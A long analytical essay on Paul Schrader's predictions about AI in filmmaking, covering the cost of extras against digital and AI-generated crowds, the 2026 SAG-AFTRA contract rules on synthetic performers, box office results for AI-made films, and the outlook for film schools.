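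He was closer if he meant the average for a big crowd. On a feature film, union terms cover only the first 85 extras. The producer can pay the rest less, down to California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour, or about $135 for eight hours. If a film hires 300 extras and pays the 215 non-union ones $160 each, the average is about $180.

But Schrader was complaining about *Wicked*, which NBC reports Universal made in the United Kingdom. The *PACT/FAA Rate Card* (2026) from Bectu, the British union for extras, lists £111.21 for a standard day, and the Film Artistes Association's *Rates of Pay for Artistes* (2026) adds £13.42 in holiday pay. The total is about $168, assuming $1.35 to the pound. *Wicked* was shot a few years earlier, when pay was presumably lower, so the extras he called plastic probably cost less than he thought.

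### How films already make crowds

Studios have long avoided paying for full crowds. The simplest method is tiling, in which the crew films a group of extras in one part of the set, moves them, films them again and joins the pieces into one shot. A production with a bigger budget may scan its extras and place moving copies behind the real ones. Effects artists can also build people entirely on a computer, as they did for the armies in *The Lord of the Rings* more than twenty years ago. With each method, filmmakers generally keep real people near the camera, where viewers look, and put the copies farther back.

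*Wicked* used both live extras and digital copies of people. One musical number used hundreds of extras, according to the Motion Picture Association's *“Wicked” Director Jon M. Chu Takes us Behind the Curtain*. To make the streets of Munchkinland and the Emerald City busier, the production brought in Dimension Studio, which records performers in three dimensions. TVBEurope's *The Wizards of Oz* reports that over two days at Elstree, 76 extras in full costume and make-up each performed a minute of planned actions and reactions inside a ring of 106 cameras.

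The effects company Framestore then placed these recordings in the finished shots, behind and around the real cast. A three-dimensional recording works from any angle, so one Munchkin can appear in several places. Dimension Studio says in *Wicked* that this is cheaper than building characters by traditional methods, but it was advertising its own service.

Some of the people who looked plastic to Schrader may therefore have been digital already. If so, he was complaining about digital copies, which is an odd reason to make more of them. If he meant the real extras, AI-generated ones would have to look just as stylised to suit the film.

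The new part of his proposal is that the studio wouldn't scan anyone in a ring of cameras. The production hired, dressed and directed 76 people before copying them to make more Munchkins. A studio that generates a crowd from a prompt saves the cost of costumes and scanning as well as wages.

### What one crowd would cost

Suppose the scene on the 1950s railway platform needs 300 travellers for four days on a Los Angeles soundstage. The director plans 40 shots, 12 of them wide enough to show the whole crowd. The extras work ten hours a day, and each also gets a three-hour paid fitting. Union extras receive $231 for eight hours, non-union extras receive an assumed $160, and both get time and a half for the last two hours.

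From September 2026 the studio adds 21.5% to union extras' wages for pension and health. The other costs are assumptions: 15% of all wages for payroll taxes and insurance, $150 per extra for costumes, $35 a day for food, and $60 a day for handling, which covers assistants, make-up and a waiting area. The table compares hiring everyone with hiring only the 85 union extras. Figures are rounded.

| | 300 extras | 85 extras |
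|---|---|---|
| Wages, including fittings | $317,000 | $115,000 |
| Pension, health, taxes and insurance | $72,000 | $42,000 |
| Costumes | $45,000 | $13,000 |
| Food | $42,000 | $12,000 |
| Handling | $72,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $549,000 | $203,000 |

At Schrader's rate, wages for 300 people would come to $216,000, so he understated his case by more than half. Clothing and feeding people does cost money, as he said, but extras in a modern scene largely clothe themselves. SAG-AFTRA's *Background Actors Contracts Digest* (2024) explains that a producer may ask them to arrive in specified clothes for no extra pay. It also allows a "walkaway lunch", where everyone buys their own food.

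The next table adds the cost of effects, and these prices are only guesses. Each wide shot costs $5,000 with tiling, or $8,000 with scanned or computer-built people, after an initial $100,000 for scanning or $150,000 for building. With AI, each wide shot costs $2,000 and each closer shot $4,000, where generated people would have to move convincingly around the actors.

| How to fill the platform | Extras hired | Effects | Total |
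|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone for four days | 300 | none | $549,000 |
| Film all the wide shots on day one, then keep 85 | 300, then 85 | none | $324,000 |
| Tile the 85 | 85 | $60,000 | $263,000 |
| Scan the 85 and multiply them | 85 | $196,000 | $399,000 |
| Build the rest on a computer | 85 | $246,000 | $449,000 |
| Generate the rest with AI | 85 | $24,000 | $227,000 |
| Generate everyone with AI | 0 | $136,000 | $136,000 |

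A sensible schedule saves $225,000 without any software. Tiling saves more, though less than it appears to, because the whole crew waits while the extras change places. Putting AI-generated people behind 85 real extras is only $36,000 cheaper than tiling, and replacing those 85 as well saves another $91,000.

Different prices would change the order of the rows. Removing the last 85 extras saves money only if filling each of the 28 closer shots costs less than about $7,200. A director who rejects many attempts could spend that quickly.

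The investor Kevin O'Leary, who acted in *Marty Supreme*, made this complaint before Schrader did. He said the film had wasted "millions" on human extras instead of using AI, according to World of Reel's *LOL* (2025). In the example above, an extra costs about $457 a day in total, so two million dollars would pay for roughly 4,400 days of extras' work. A long shoot with period crowds could need that many. But the full sum would be a waste only if AI could replace the extras for free and do the job just as well.

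### The 2026 contract

SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP began talks on 9 February 2026, broke off for six weeks in the spring, and reached a tentative deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Voting opened on 14 May and closed on 4 June, a week after the keynote. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91.42% voted in favour on a turnout of 19.25%. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted for the contract. It runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 and raises minimum pay by 3% each July.

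The 2023 contract already required studios to tell the union before using a synthetic performer in a human role, and to bargain over it. The new contract adds a principle "strongly favoring human performances". Studios also agree that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

Nobody defined that phrase, but the value has to be greater than what either a human or a digital replica of a human could bring. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* gives the reasoning of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator. If a producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for an actor, the union will ask why a replica of an actor can't do it, since the replica's owner would have to consent and be paid.

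A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer has to notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, and thinks producers' uncertainty about the result "is itself a deterrent".

The union had been expected to ask for something simpler, a payment equal to the wages an actor would have received. This was known as the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood. The studios rejected it, saying their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The tax would have removed most of the saving on wages each time a studio used a synthetic performer, whereas the test relies on producers fearing an argument they might win. RedShark News (2026) reports that some critics inside the union are unconvinced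 by the test.

The rules on copying extras are much more specific. Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), which the new contract builds on, a studio must tell extras about a scan 48 hours ahead, or at booking if that is later, and get their signed consent. Time in the scanner counts as work, and extras scanned on a separate day get a full day's pay. To use the copy in another film, the studio must ask again and pay at least the daily minimum. It can't get that permission when it first hires the person, so extras don't have to agree to later uses to get the job.

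The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists what changed in 2026. The most useful change for extras is that replicas made from ordinary footage now have the same protection as scanned ones. This closes a large gap, because software can now make a replica without a ring of 106 cameras. Studios must also have a reason they could state for each scan, though they needn't volunteer it. They must restrict access to replicas, and they remain responsible for them after a sale unless the union approves the buyer. During a strike, they can't use a replica if its use requires consent and the person could have refused to work. They can use an extra's fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans only for the film the extra is in, apart from purposes such as opening a security door. No replica of a child may appear nude or in simulated sex.

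Two further changes mainly concern actors with speaking parts. For films that start shooting from July 2027, a studio will need consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. An actor who supplies a ready-made replica will earn at least the daily minimum for it, plus residuals if a live performance would earn them. The union got less on AI training. A studio that sells an outside company the right to train a public AI system on performances must tell the union and, if asked, discuss payment.

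### Does the test protect extras?

The synthetic-performer test certainly covers an AI-generated detective or informer. It is much less clear that it covers the travellers on the platform.

The rules on replicas repeatedly refer to a "performer or background actor", but the rule on synthetic performers refers only to a "natural performer" and a "human role". In these contracts, performers and background actors have different jobs and different pay, so a studio could argue that the negotiators left extras out on purpose. The union could reply that a traveller on a platform is obviously a human role, and that the rule exists because of its "potential impact on employment", which includes union extras' jobs. Both arguments are reasonable, and an arbitrator may have to decide between them.

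Non-union extras have less protection. The 2023 rule covers a synthetic performer who replaces someone "who would have been engaged under this Agreement", and a non-union extra would not have been. A blurred figure in the distance might not count anyway, because a synthetic performer must give the "clear impression" of being a real one. The rule also doesn't cover crowds made with ordinary computer graphics and effects, which the 2023 definition of generative AI excludes.

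The limit of 85 determines how many of the extras on a feature get union terms. It doesn't require a studio to hire 85 people either, and a director who writes the crowd out of the script needn't hire any extras. In television the limit was 25 and is now 26. *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026) adds that the limit of 85 also applies to streaming films that cost at least $30 million and run at least 85 minutes.

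The contract does forbid studios to use replicas of extras to fill those union places. But a generated traveller isn't a replica of anyone, so the wording gives extras less protection against being replaced by invented people than by copies of themselves. A studio that wanted to film on an empty platform would therefore do better to invent travellers than to copy extras.

If the test does apply to extras, Schrader's proposal would probably fail it. He argued that generated extras would be cheaper and look no worse than real ones. Saving money doesn't obviously benefit the film, and looking no worse falls well short of "significant additional value". A month of bargaining over a few $231 travellers would also cost more than hiring them.

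### What the money buys

Extras in the union can qualify for its health plan either by earning enough or by working enough days under union contracts, and non-union days don't count. An extra who only just qualifies could lose health cover as well as pay if software replaced them for a few of those days. An estimate of lost wages leaves out this harm, which depends on who loses the days as well as how many are lost.

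Extra work is also a way into the business. Traditionally, a non-union extra has qualified for union membership after three days of work on union terms. If the director gives an extra a line, the extra moves up to a performer's pay, sometimes with residuals. Most extras never get a line, and the work is poor training for an actor, but it is one of the few jobs on a film set that needs no training or contacts.

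Real crowds can also affect the filmmaking. Pablo Helman, an effects supervisor on *Wicked*, says a director makes different choices when people are there, because the camera has something to point at. "That's when happy accidents happen," he says in Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Wicked tackled ‘one of the most difficult things you can do’*. He was talking about stand-ins for digital animals, who interact with the actors far more than a distant Munchkin does, so his point probably applies to the traveller who bumps into the detective but not to the one boarding the train behind them.

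The obvious reply is that digital crowds have been replacing extras for decades without anyone calling it the end of cinema. This is a good reply when the extras are at the back of the crowd. Few studios would pay 300 people if they could film 85 and copy them, and AI-generated figures in the background mostly take work from effects artists. The reply is weaker for extras near the camera, because the older methods still relied on real people there.

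No one seems to have published a count of the days extras worked in 2025 or 2026. The nearest figure is a forecast in SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts* (2023) of an additional 10,700 days of union work for extras each year, about what 43 people would do working full time. The wider fall in Los Angeles film employment began in 2022, before AI-generated crowds were much use, so even a sharp drop in extras' work would not show that AI had caused it.

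On these figures, a big studio has little reason to stop paying extras. Removing the last 85 people from the platform would save about 0.06% of a $150 million budget, and the director would lose the only travellers who can react to the actors. The studio should keep paying the extras near the camera, and it can generate the ones at the back if it likes the result.

Schrader's proposal makes more sense for films of the size he usually makes. The full crowd of 300 would have cost nearly a sixth of *First Reformed*'s $3.5 million budget. A director on that budget would normally cut the crowd from the script. Generating most of it would therefore give the film a scene it couldn't otherwise have, and very few extras would lose a day's work.

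## Whether audiences will pay to see a synthetic star

Schrader's forecast about AI stars is easier to check than most predictions about art because box office results can test it. He expected someone to make a film with an AI protagonist, the film to make money, and the audience to want "the next one". One of these could happen without the others. A low-budget film might profit from curiosity without anyone wanting a sequel, and people might love a synthetic character they only watch for free.

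He also specified "not a hybrid". Without that condition, the prediction would have come true long ago. Gollum in *The Lord of the Rings* is a computer-made creature, but the animators worked from the movements, expressions and voice of Andy Serkis, the actor who played him. *Avatar* (2009) used much the same method for its blue aliens and became the highest-grossing film ever made. Audiences will pay to see computer-made characters, at least when actors play them.

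The exclusion also makes commercial sense. A star that depended on Serkis would not be free labor, since the studio had to pay him, and he could also have turned down the next film.

A character with a generated face and an actor's voice is only partly synthetic, just as Woody in *Toy Story* is partly Tom Hanks. A director who makes an expression in front of a webcam for the software to copy is also acting, while one who types instructions for the expression is not. On a strict reading, then, Schrader needs a lead that people may write and direct but nobody performs, with a face, body and voice that all come from software.

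### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is the closest example so far of the star Schrader described. Particle6, a production company founded by the actor Eline van der Velden, created her. Van der Velden presented Norwood at an industry event in Zurich in September 2025 and said that talent agencies were interested. Vanity Fair's *The Elephant in the Room* (2025) describes agencies as "supposedly" fighting over her. The claim calls for some caution because it came from the people selling her. The claim made Norwood famous when she had done little more than a comedy sketch.

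In July 2026, Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in a feature called *Misaligned*. ABC11's *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) quotes the press release, which describes a coming-of-age comedy-drama "infused with existential AI chaos" and set in a digital world called the Tillyverse. The film was in early development, and Particle6 doesn't seem to have given a release date. Morales (2026) reports widespread backlash from the industry in *AI actor Tilly Norwood will debut in feature film Misaligned*.

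*Misaligned* will be an easier test than the one Schrader set. Its viewers only have to accept an AI character in a world made of software, where a slightly wrong smile can pass as part of the joke, while viewers of *Taxi Driver* have to believe in a man driving around New York. Van der Velden calls the film "funny, chaotic and self-aware", according to ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026). This approach is probably wise for a first film, but a success wouldn't show that Norwood could carry a drama about people.

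Norwood also shows that a synthetic star can have a bad reputation. Duke University points out that human actors get injured, quarrel with the crew and sometimes behave in ways that hurt a finished film's takings, and argues that AI actors carry none of these risks. Yet the actors' union was hostile to Norwood before she had a film to promote. She can't misbehave herself, but any scandal about her owner's conduct or its training data will damage her reputation.

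### Films made for almost nothing

Ganz reported that in October 2025 Schrader thought the first AI feature was two years away, but *Dreams of Violets* played at the Tribeca festival in New York in June 2026, and it wasn't the first AI-generated feature. PetaPixel's *A Feature-Length AI-Generated ‘Live Action’ Movie Is Premiering at Tribeca* (2026) explains that the novelty was a major festival accepting one made to look like live action.

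The film lasts about 75 minutes and concerns the killing of thousands of Iranians during the uprising of January 2026. Ash and Pooya Koosha, both first-time filmmakers, made it in two months for less than $2,000, according to *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release from the production company, Fountain 0. The subject is a good reason to use this method, because a crew could hardly have gone to Iran to film it.

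Critics disagreed about the film. TheWrap found the reason for making it more interesting than the way the Kooshas made it. In *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to*, the A.V. Club's reviewer called Tribeca's decision to show it "a terrible mistake" and thought it disrespected the dead. The reviewer also noticed how excited people at the screening were about the budget, but a festival crowd's excitement about a budget is weak evidence that ordinary filmgoers would buy a ticket.

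The price also seems to leave out the filmmakers' time. If two people worked full time for two months at California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour, their labour would cost about $11,600, nearly six times the reported budget. *Dreams of Violets* is still very cheap, but hiring the Kooshas would cost a studio more than the roughly $2,000 they spent.

*Hell Grind*, a 90-minute horror film, reportedly cost about $500,000 and took two weeks to make, so generating a film is not always cheap. Its maker, Higgsfield, sells AI video tools and showed the film in Cannes in May. Barlow (2026) saw it at the London premiere and, in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in two weeks*, told Hollywood it could "stop panicking", for now.

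*The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You* (Patton, 2026) reports that Higgsfield then opened a free online academy where anyone can see the prompts behind *Hell Grind*. A studio that hoped to make its money from ticket sales would be unlikely to give those away. Higgsfield can profit from the film, though not in the way Schrader meant, if it persuades people to pay for the software, even if nobody pays to see the film itself.

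### *Sanxingdui* at the Chinese box office

The first large commercial test came in China with *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute science-fiction film that Bona Film Group produced without actors. It opened on 23 October 2026, with more than 10,000 screenings scheduled for the first day. By the following Monday it had earned 1.21 million yuan, or about $181,000, according to *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* (Lang, 2026).

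That is about 121 yuan a screening, even if cinemas had cancelled every showing after the first day. At an assumed 40 yuan a ticket, the average audience was about three people.

Ticket sales didn't improve. The film had earned $253,000 after 11 days, and the most optimistic forecast for its full run was $460,000, according to Lang's *China's First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (2026). TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) puts the total at about 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) after three weeks.

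A film breaks even when the producers' share of ticket sales covers what they spent:

**ticket sales needed = (production cost + advertising) ÷ producers' share**

Bona gives the production cost as just over 10 million yuan, or $1.5 million. If 40% of the ticket price reaches the producers after taxes and the cinemas' share, *Sanxingdui* needed 25 million yuan in ticket sales, or about 625,000 tickets, to cover that cost, excluding advertising. It sold about 45,000 tickets, so Bona's share would be 720,000 yuan, about 7% of the cost.

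The actual loss may be larger. Bona says nearly 100 people worked on the film for over two years. If they had all worked full time, the published cost of $1.5 million would come to about $7,500 per person per year, even if the software were free. Either most of them worked on it only occasionally or the published cost is incomplete. TechSpot reports costs in the tens of millions of yuan. At 30 million yuan, the film would have needed more than 40 times its actual ticket sales to break even.

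Jiang Defu, Bona's chief operating officer, acknowledged the lukewarm reception but called the film an important experiment, "the first to be tested by the audience". *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) also quotes two people who discussed the film on social media. One was "totally traumatized", and the other admired how cheaply AI lets people tell stories. Chinese box office revenue was down 30% that year, but that doesn't explain why screenings averaged only three people.

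*Niu Lai*, a crude animated film by Xin Yumeng and his mother, came out in the same bad year. It earned about 7,700 yuan in its first ten days. After clips of its stiff animation spread online, people went to laugh at it together, and it earned more than 64 million yuan, nearly $10 million. On the assumptions above, that would have paid for *Sanxingdui* two and a half times.

Lang warns against drawing a universal rule from these two films, and *Niu Lai* was a very odd hit. But its success makes it harder to argue that *Sanxingdui* flopped because its images weren't good enough yet, since Chinese audiences had just paid to see much worse ones. Bad films with human casts flop too, and audiences may simply have thought *Sanxingdui* was a bad film. TechSpot describes its story as disjointed.

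Schrader has a fairly good defence here, because his prediction was about protagonists, not spectacle. Bona promoted *Sanxingdui* as a technical breakthrough, and nobody seems to have tried to make its archaeologist a star. The failure shows that "made with AI" is a poor reason to buy a ticket, which Schrader had more or less said already.

### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

The next test, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. It is a set of science-fiction stories about a dying Earth. About 31 people made it, and AI generated every image, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Two days after the opening, Camp (2026) reported in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* that the first reactions were mixed. The film is due to open more widely in late January 2027, and Brooks (2026) says in *Gods Don't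 Give Gifts* that big cinema chains will show it.

Zack London, the director of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, already has an audience on YouTube, where he posts AI-generated clips on his channel, Gossip Goblin. In *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, TheWrap's Roger Cheng (2026) compares him to Kane Parsons and other YouTubers who have had surprise hits in cinemas. London's followers know that he uses AI and like the results, so if they don't pay to see the film, other audiences probably won't either.

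A hit would be harder to interpret, because an anthology has no single protagonist and London's fans may buy tickets out of loyalty to London. The film also features the singer Grimes, whom Takahashi (2026) credits with four billion views and streams in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*. Her appearance is AI-generated, according to gen-ai.news' *AI Movie ‘Gods Don’t Give Gifts’ Gets Serious with AI-Generated Grimes Cameo* (2026). The film's most heavily promoted face therefore belongs to a real person who was already famous.

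That is a sensible way to sell a film, and the makers have also advertised in Times Square. AI can make a film very cheap to produce, but it doesn't make people aware of it. The table shows how many tickets three films would have to sell in America if a ticket cost $12, half of that reached the producers, and each film spent $1 million on advertising. These assumptions are rough, and I use *First Reformed* to represent Schrader's usual kind of film.

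| Production cost | Ticket sales needed | Tickets needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (*Dreams of Violets*) | $2.0m | 167,000 |
| $500,000 (*Hell Grind*) | $3.0m | 250,000 |
| $3.5m (*First Reformed*) | $9.0m | 750,000 |

*First Reformed* cost 1,750 times as much to make as *Dreams of Violets* but would need only four and a half times as many viewers to break even. When production is nearly free, most of the money goes to marketing. A famous actor helps with that by giving interviews and drawing fans, so a producer who saves the actor's fee may have to spend some of it on advertising.

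### What people say and what they watch

Cheng reports that younger audiences strongly resist even the idea of AI-generated films. TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’* also describes audiences as turning against them. These attitudes are useful to know, but people who say they would never watch an AI actor are usually answering about AI in general. They haven't seen the film, and they lose nothing if they are wrong.

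What people watch, however, suggests that AI-generated drama has an audience. More than 120,000 microdramas (the short dramas described earlier) came out in China in the first quarter of 2026. Over 95% of them were AI-generated, compared with almost none a year earlier, according to figures from the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that Ganglani quotes. Some cost as little as $3,000. These figures count releases, not viewers, but companies would be unlikely to keep making so many if nobody watched. TechSpot's writer adds that his elderly father spends hours a day watching AI-generated clips of this kind, though he doesn't understand Mandarin.

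Michael Berry, a University of California professor quoted by TechSpot, suggests that Chinese viewers treat AI-generated material as cheap entertainment for their phones and don't want to pay for it at the cinema. Stanley Rosen of the University of Southern California also doubts that people would go to the cinema for an AI film unless it was as good as *Avatar* or the Chinese animated hit *Nezha 2*. He thinks such films may be better suited to streaming. If so, Schrader could be right that people will care about synthetic characters but wrong that they will "spend our money" on them, at least at the cinema.

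In a 2022 study by the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid, people could not reliably tell generated faces from photographs of real ones. They were right about 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another group rated the generated faces as a little more trustworthy than the real ones, at 4.82 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale. But these were still images of strangers, and finding a face trustworthy for a moment is very different from caring what happens to a character for two hours.

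Viewers in that study also didn't know which faces were generated. A film's audience usually will, and the experiment on film synopses suggests that knowing would lower their opinion. A director can keep quiet about AI used in the background. Ben Affleck said he used it for "lots of things" in his Netflix thriller *Animals* but was reluctant to say which, because films should "foster the illusion of reality". A studio can't easily hide that its star is synthetic, because journalists will ask to meet her.

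Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people will pay to watch a synthetic lead, though it wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could film a short scene with an actor and generate a matching version without one. Half the viewers of each version would be told that the lead was human and half that it was synthetic. Everyone would then choose between $5 and the next episode. Comparing the four groups would show whether people object to the performance or only to the label. If 40% of one group chose the episode and 30% of another, about 350 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

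### Mickey Mouse and Hatsune Miku

People readily care about things that aren't alive. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly all of them described it as a story about characters, often with the large triangle as a bully. Children have cried over Bambi for more than eighty years. A well-made synthetic actor in a good story would probably move at least some viewers too.

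The usual reply is that people made the deer. Animators choose each expression, often after studying their own faces in a mirror, and a voice actor supplies the timing. The audience may be responding to those performances without thinking about them. This is a good reason to doubt that cartoons settle the matter, but it also helps Schrader's case. If animators can put feeling into a drawing, his "pixelator" may be able to put it into a generated face. The reply is strongest against films made without that kind of care.

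Hatsune Miku is a better precedent for him than Mickey Mouse. She is a Japanese pop singer who began in 2007 as the mascot of a program that synthesises singing, and crowds buy tickets to see her projected on a stage. The same character has kept drawing them back for nearly twenty years. The program built her voice from recordings of an actor, Saki Fujita, though, and her popularity owes a lot to her fans, who write many of her songs. Those fans helped to create her, whereas a studio would be offering the public a leading man it had already finished.

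Fans also follow the lives of human stars. They know about the divorce, the comeback and the stunt that broke an ankle, and they watch the next film with these in mind. When an old actor plays an old man, part of the pleasure is that he really has aged. A company could invent a biography for a synthetic star, and fans might follow it as wrestling fans happily follow storylines they know are scripted, but the star would have nothing at risk. When Tom Cruise hangs from an aeroplane, the film's marketing stresses that he really did it.

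Schrader's main reply is that a synthetic star is always available, but this is less of an advantage than it sounds. Stars are valuable partly because there aren't many of them and each can make only a film or two a year. If one company can generate a charming leading man who is always available, so can its competitors. Audiences could have hundreds to choose from and no reason to prefer one. Each company would then have to spend heavily to make its character stand out, and might be unable to copyright the generated face. Disney solved a similar problem with Mickey Mouse, but it took decades of films, toys and theme parks.

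Availability helps more once a character is popular, because a company that owned a successful synthetic detective could release a new case every few months. A synthetic star is therefore more likely to appear in a long-running series, perhaps first on phones or television, than in a single film in cinemas. A series would also fit Schrader's remark about *NCIS*.

### The Academy's rule

In May 2026 the Academy ruled that only human performances can compete for acting Oscars and only human-written scripts for writing Oscars. According to Duke University, rules like these protect actors in prominent parts but leave room for AI in minor roles and crowds. The Academy's rules don't stop anyone from making or showing a film with a synthetic lead, and such a film could presumably still compete for other awards.

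Actors can still have help from software. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) describes how *The Brutalist* won three Oscars in 2025, including Best Actor, despite a controversy over its use of AI. The filmmakers had used AI to improve the leads' Hungarian pronunciation. Adrien Brody still gave the performance, so a similar film, which Schrader would call a hybrid, would probably qualify under the new rule.

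The Academy decided that *Gods Don't Give Gifts* couldn't compete for best animated feature, although its producer, Edward Saatchi, is offering it to cinemas as animation. The film was having an Oscar-qualifying run in Los Angeles anyway, so its makers may hope for a different category or may just want the publicity.

The Academy's rule will have little commercial effect on most films. Horror films, action films, children's cartoons and Chinese microdramas don't need acting prizes to make money. The rule matters more for small, gloomy dramas like Schrader's, which can't afford much advertising, because an acting nomination gives people a reason to see them. His only Oscar nomination was for writing *First Reformed*, and Ethan Hawke's performance as the pastor was a large part of that film's appeal.

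Schrader could still be nominated for writing the all-AI film *Three Guns at Dawn*, since he wrote the script himself. If he ever filmed "The Collection Agency", he would have to show that he, not ChatGPT, wrote it.

### What would settle it

Schrader doesn't seem to have set a date for his prediction of a profitable AI protagonist. The end of 2029 would be a fair deadline. In 2025 he forecast the first AI feature for autumn 2027, so a star could appear by about then, with two years left for a sequel. A much later deadline would make the prediction too open-ended to test.

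The costs should include wages, software and advertising, and the income should come from audiences through tickets, rentals or streaming fees. Money from investors or sales of AI tools shouldn't count. The lead should look like a live-action human, because people already pay to see cartoons.

| What happens by the end of 2029 | Verdict on Schrader |
|---|---|
| A film with a wholly generated lead makes a profit, and so does a second film with the same character | He was right |
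| The first film makes a profit but the sequel flops | Right about the money, wrong about the star |
| At least eight such films get a proper release and none makes a profit | He was wrong, at least for this decade |
| Hardly anyone releases one | Nobody knows |
| The hit has an actor's movements or voice behind it | It's a hybrid and doesn't count |

The sequel matters because of *Niu Lai*. People sometimes pay to see a film because it is strange, and the first convincing synthetic lead will be, but they are less likely to pay for the same novelty twice.

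Eight failures are needed because most films lose money anyway. If one comparable film in three normally makes a profit, which is only a guess, all eight would fail by chance about 4% of the time, while three would all fail about 30% of the time. It is therefore too early to dismiss Schrader because of *Sanxingdui*.

There should be enough films to test whether audiences will pay to see a synthetic star. Bona has another AI science-fiction film in production and one based on mythology in development. TechRadar reports that Jeffrey Katzenberg, who until recently dismissed AI output as "slop", is starting an AI studio. *The Gifted*, an AI-generated trailer, has won a competition that puts $2.5 million towards a full-length version. However, some of these films may use human actors, and an American producer who wants a synthetic lead may have to bargain with SAG-AFTRA first.

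So many people are trying, and production costs are so low, that one of them will probably make a profitable film with a synthetic lead before 2030. I would bet against a sequel, because none of the films released so far has produced a character audiences are asking to see again, and the best-known synthetic performer is famous mainly because it annoyed actors. A streaming series could change that, but outsiders would know only if the company published its viewing figures.

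## Whether AI will upend film schools

In the keynote, Schrader claimed that a film school can keep its students by hiring technologists but not by showing them old movies. He also claimed that his own kind of career is ending, telling the young people listening, "That's not going to work for you." Either claim could be right without the other. A school might fill every place by teaching AI, and its graduates might still find no work in the industry.

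Schrader has a master's degree from UCLA's film school. The school's dean called AI "the electricity of our century" three weeks before the keynote, in *Dean Celine OPENING REMARKS on May 8* (2026). The dean had asked the chatbot Claude for stories based on personal memories, and found them so well targeted that reading them aloud was almost embarrassing. The dean and Schrader seem to agree that the change is enormous, but how much it hurts a film school depends on what its students are paying for.

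### What a film school sells

Film students pay for training in crafts such as editing and camerawork, the use of equipment, classmates to make films with, introductions to people who hire, and teaching in film history. In America this can cost a quarter of a million dollars.

Of the things film schools offer, equipment is the most exposed to AI. Schools have cameras, lights and soundstages that students can't afford, and AI lets students create a passable train station on screen without any of them. But cheap cameras and free software had already reduced this advantage, and TheWrap's *The Top 50 Film Schools of 2026* (2026) found that schools were still investing heavily in production facilities, with AI as one part of a larger spending programme.

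Craft teaching is a more complicated case, and it poses problems for Schrader's advice about techies. Justin Trevor Winters, who teaches screenwriting at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, spent a year preparing a course on producing and screenwriting with AI and revised the syllabus more than a dozen times. After he had taught it for one term, new video generators came out and he had to update it again, according to TheWrap's *At Film Schools This Fall, AI Is the Hottest Subject*. D.W. Moffett, who chairs film and television at the Savannah College of Art and Design, told TheWrap it was "absurd" to assume he would know more about AI than a 24-year-old immersed in it.

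Knowledge of particular AI tools therefore goes out of date before a student graduates, and the companies that make the tools have every reason to offer free training. Patton describes one that already does, the maker of *Hell Grind*. A school that relied on techies would be charging students for what they could most easily learn for free. Knowledge of lighting and editing lasts longer, because a student who understands why a shot is badly lit can apply that with any tool.

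AI could also make film history more useful. Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* from 3,229 AI generations, according to *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026). If the finished film has 200 shots, he rejected about 15 of every 16 attempts. People learn to make such choices partly by watching many good films. Old movies are cheap to watch at home, though, so Schrader may be right that screenings alone won't keep anyone enrolled. A teacher can still make students watch a film they would never have picked and argue with them about it.

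Anthony Giacchino's students made an AI-assisted film about Joe Petrosino, an early twentieth-century New York detective. For the first two weeks they used no computers, and instead walked the streets where he had worked and read old newspapers. In SIGGRAPH's *Rethinking Filmmaking Education Through Generative AI* (2026), Giacchino credits the result to research, design and editorial judgement as well as the software. He is describing his own course, but starting with research makes sense, because a student who knows nothing about the period can't spot historical errors in the software's output.

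The value of classmates is harder to assess. A student who can generate a crowd and a leading man needs fewer friends to help on a shoot. But Philip Weinman, a senior studying screenwriting at Chapman University, told The Panther in *I went to the Tilly Norwood symposium so you didn’t have to* that "the whole point of creativity is to struggle with people and have friction." Many students would happily give up some of that friction, but they would also lose touch with the people most likely to hire them in ten years.

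Introductions may become more valuable, since more people will be able to make a film and the hard part will be getting anyone to watch it. An agent asked Winters for star students who used AI and turned down talented ones who didn't. "I meet talented people all the time," the agent explained. Winters named nine companies where his students have found jobs, but most of them sell AI tools or use them to make films. These jobs are good evidence that AI companies hire people who know AI, but weaker evidence about the rest of Hollywood.

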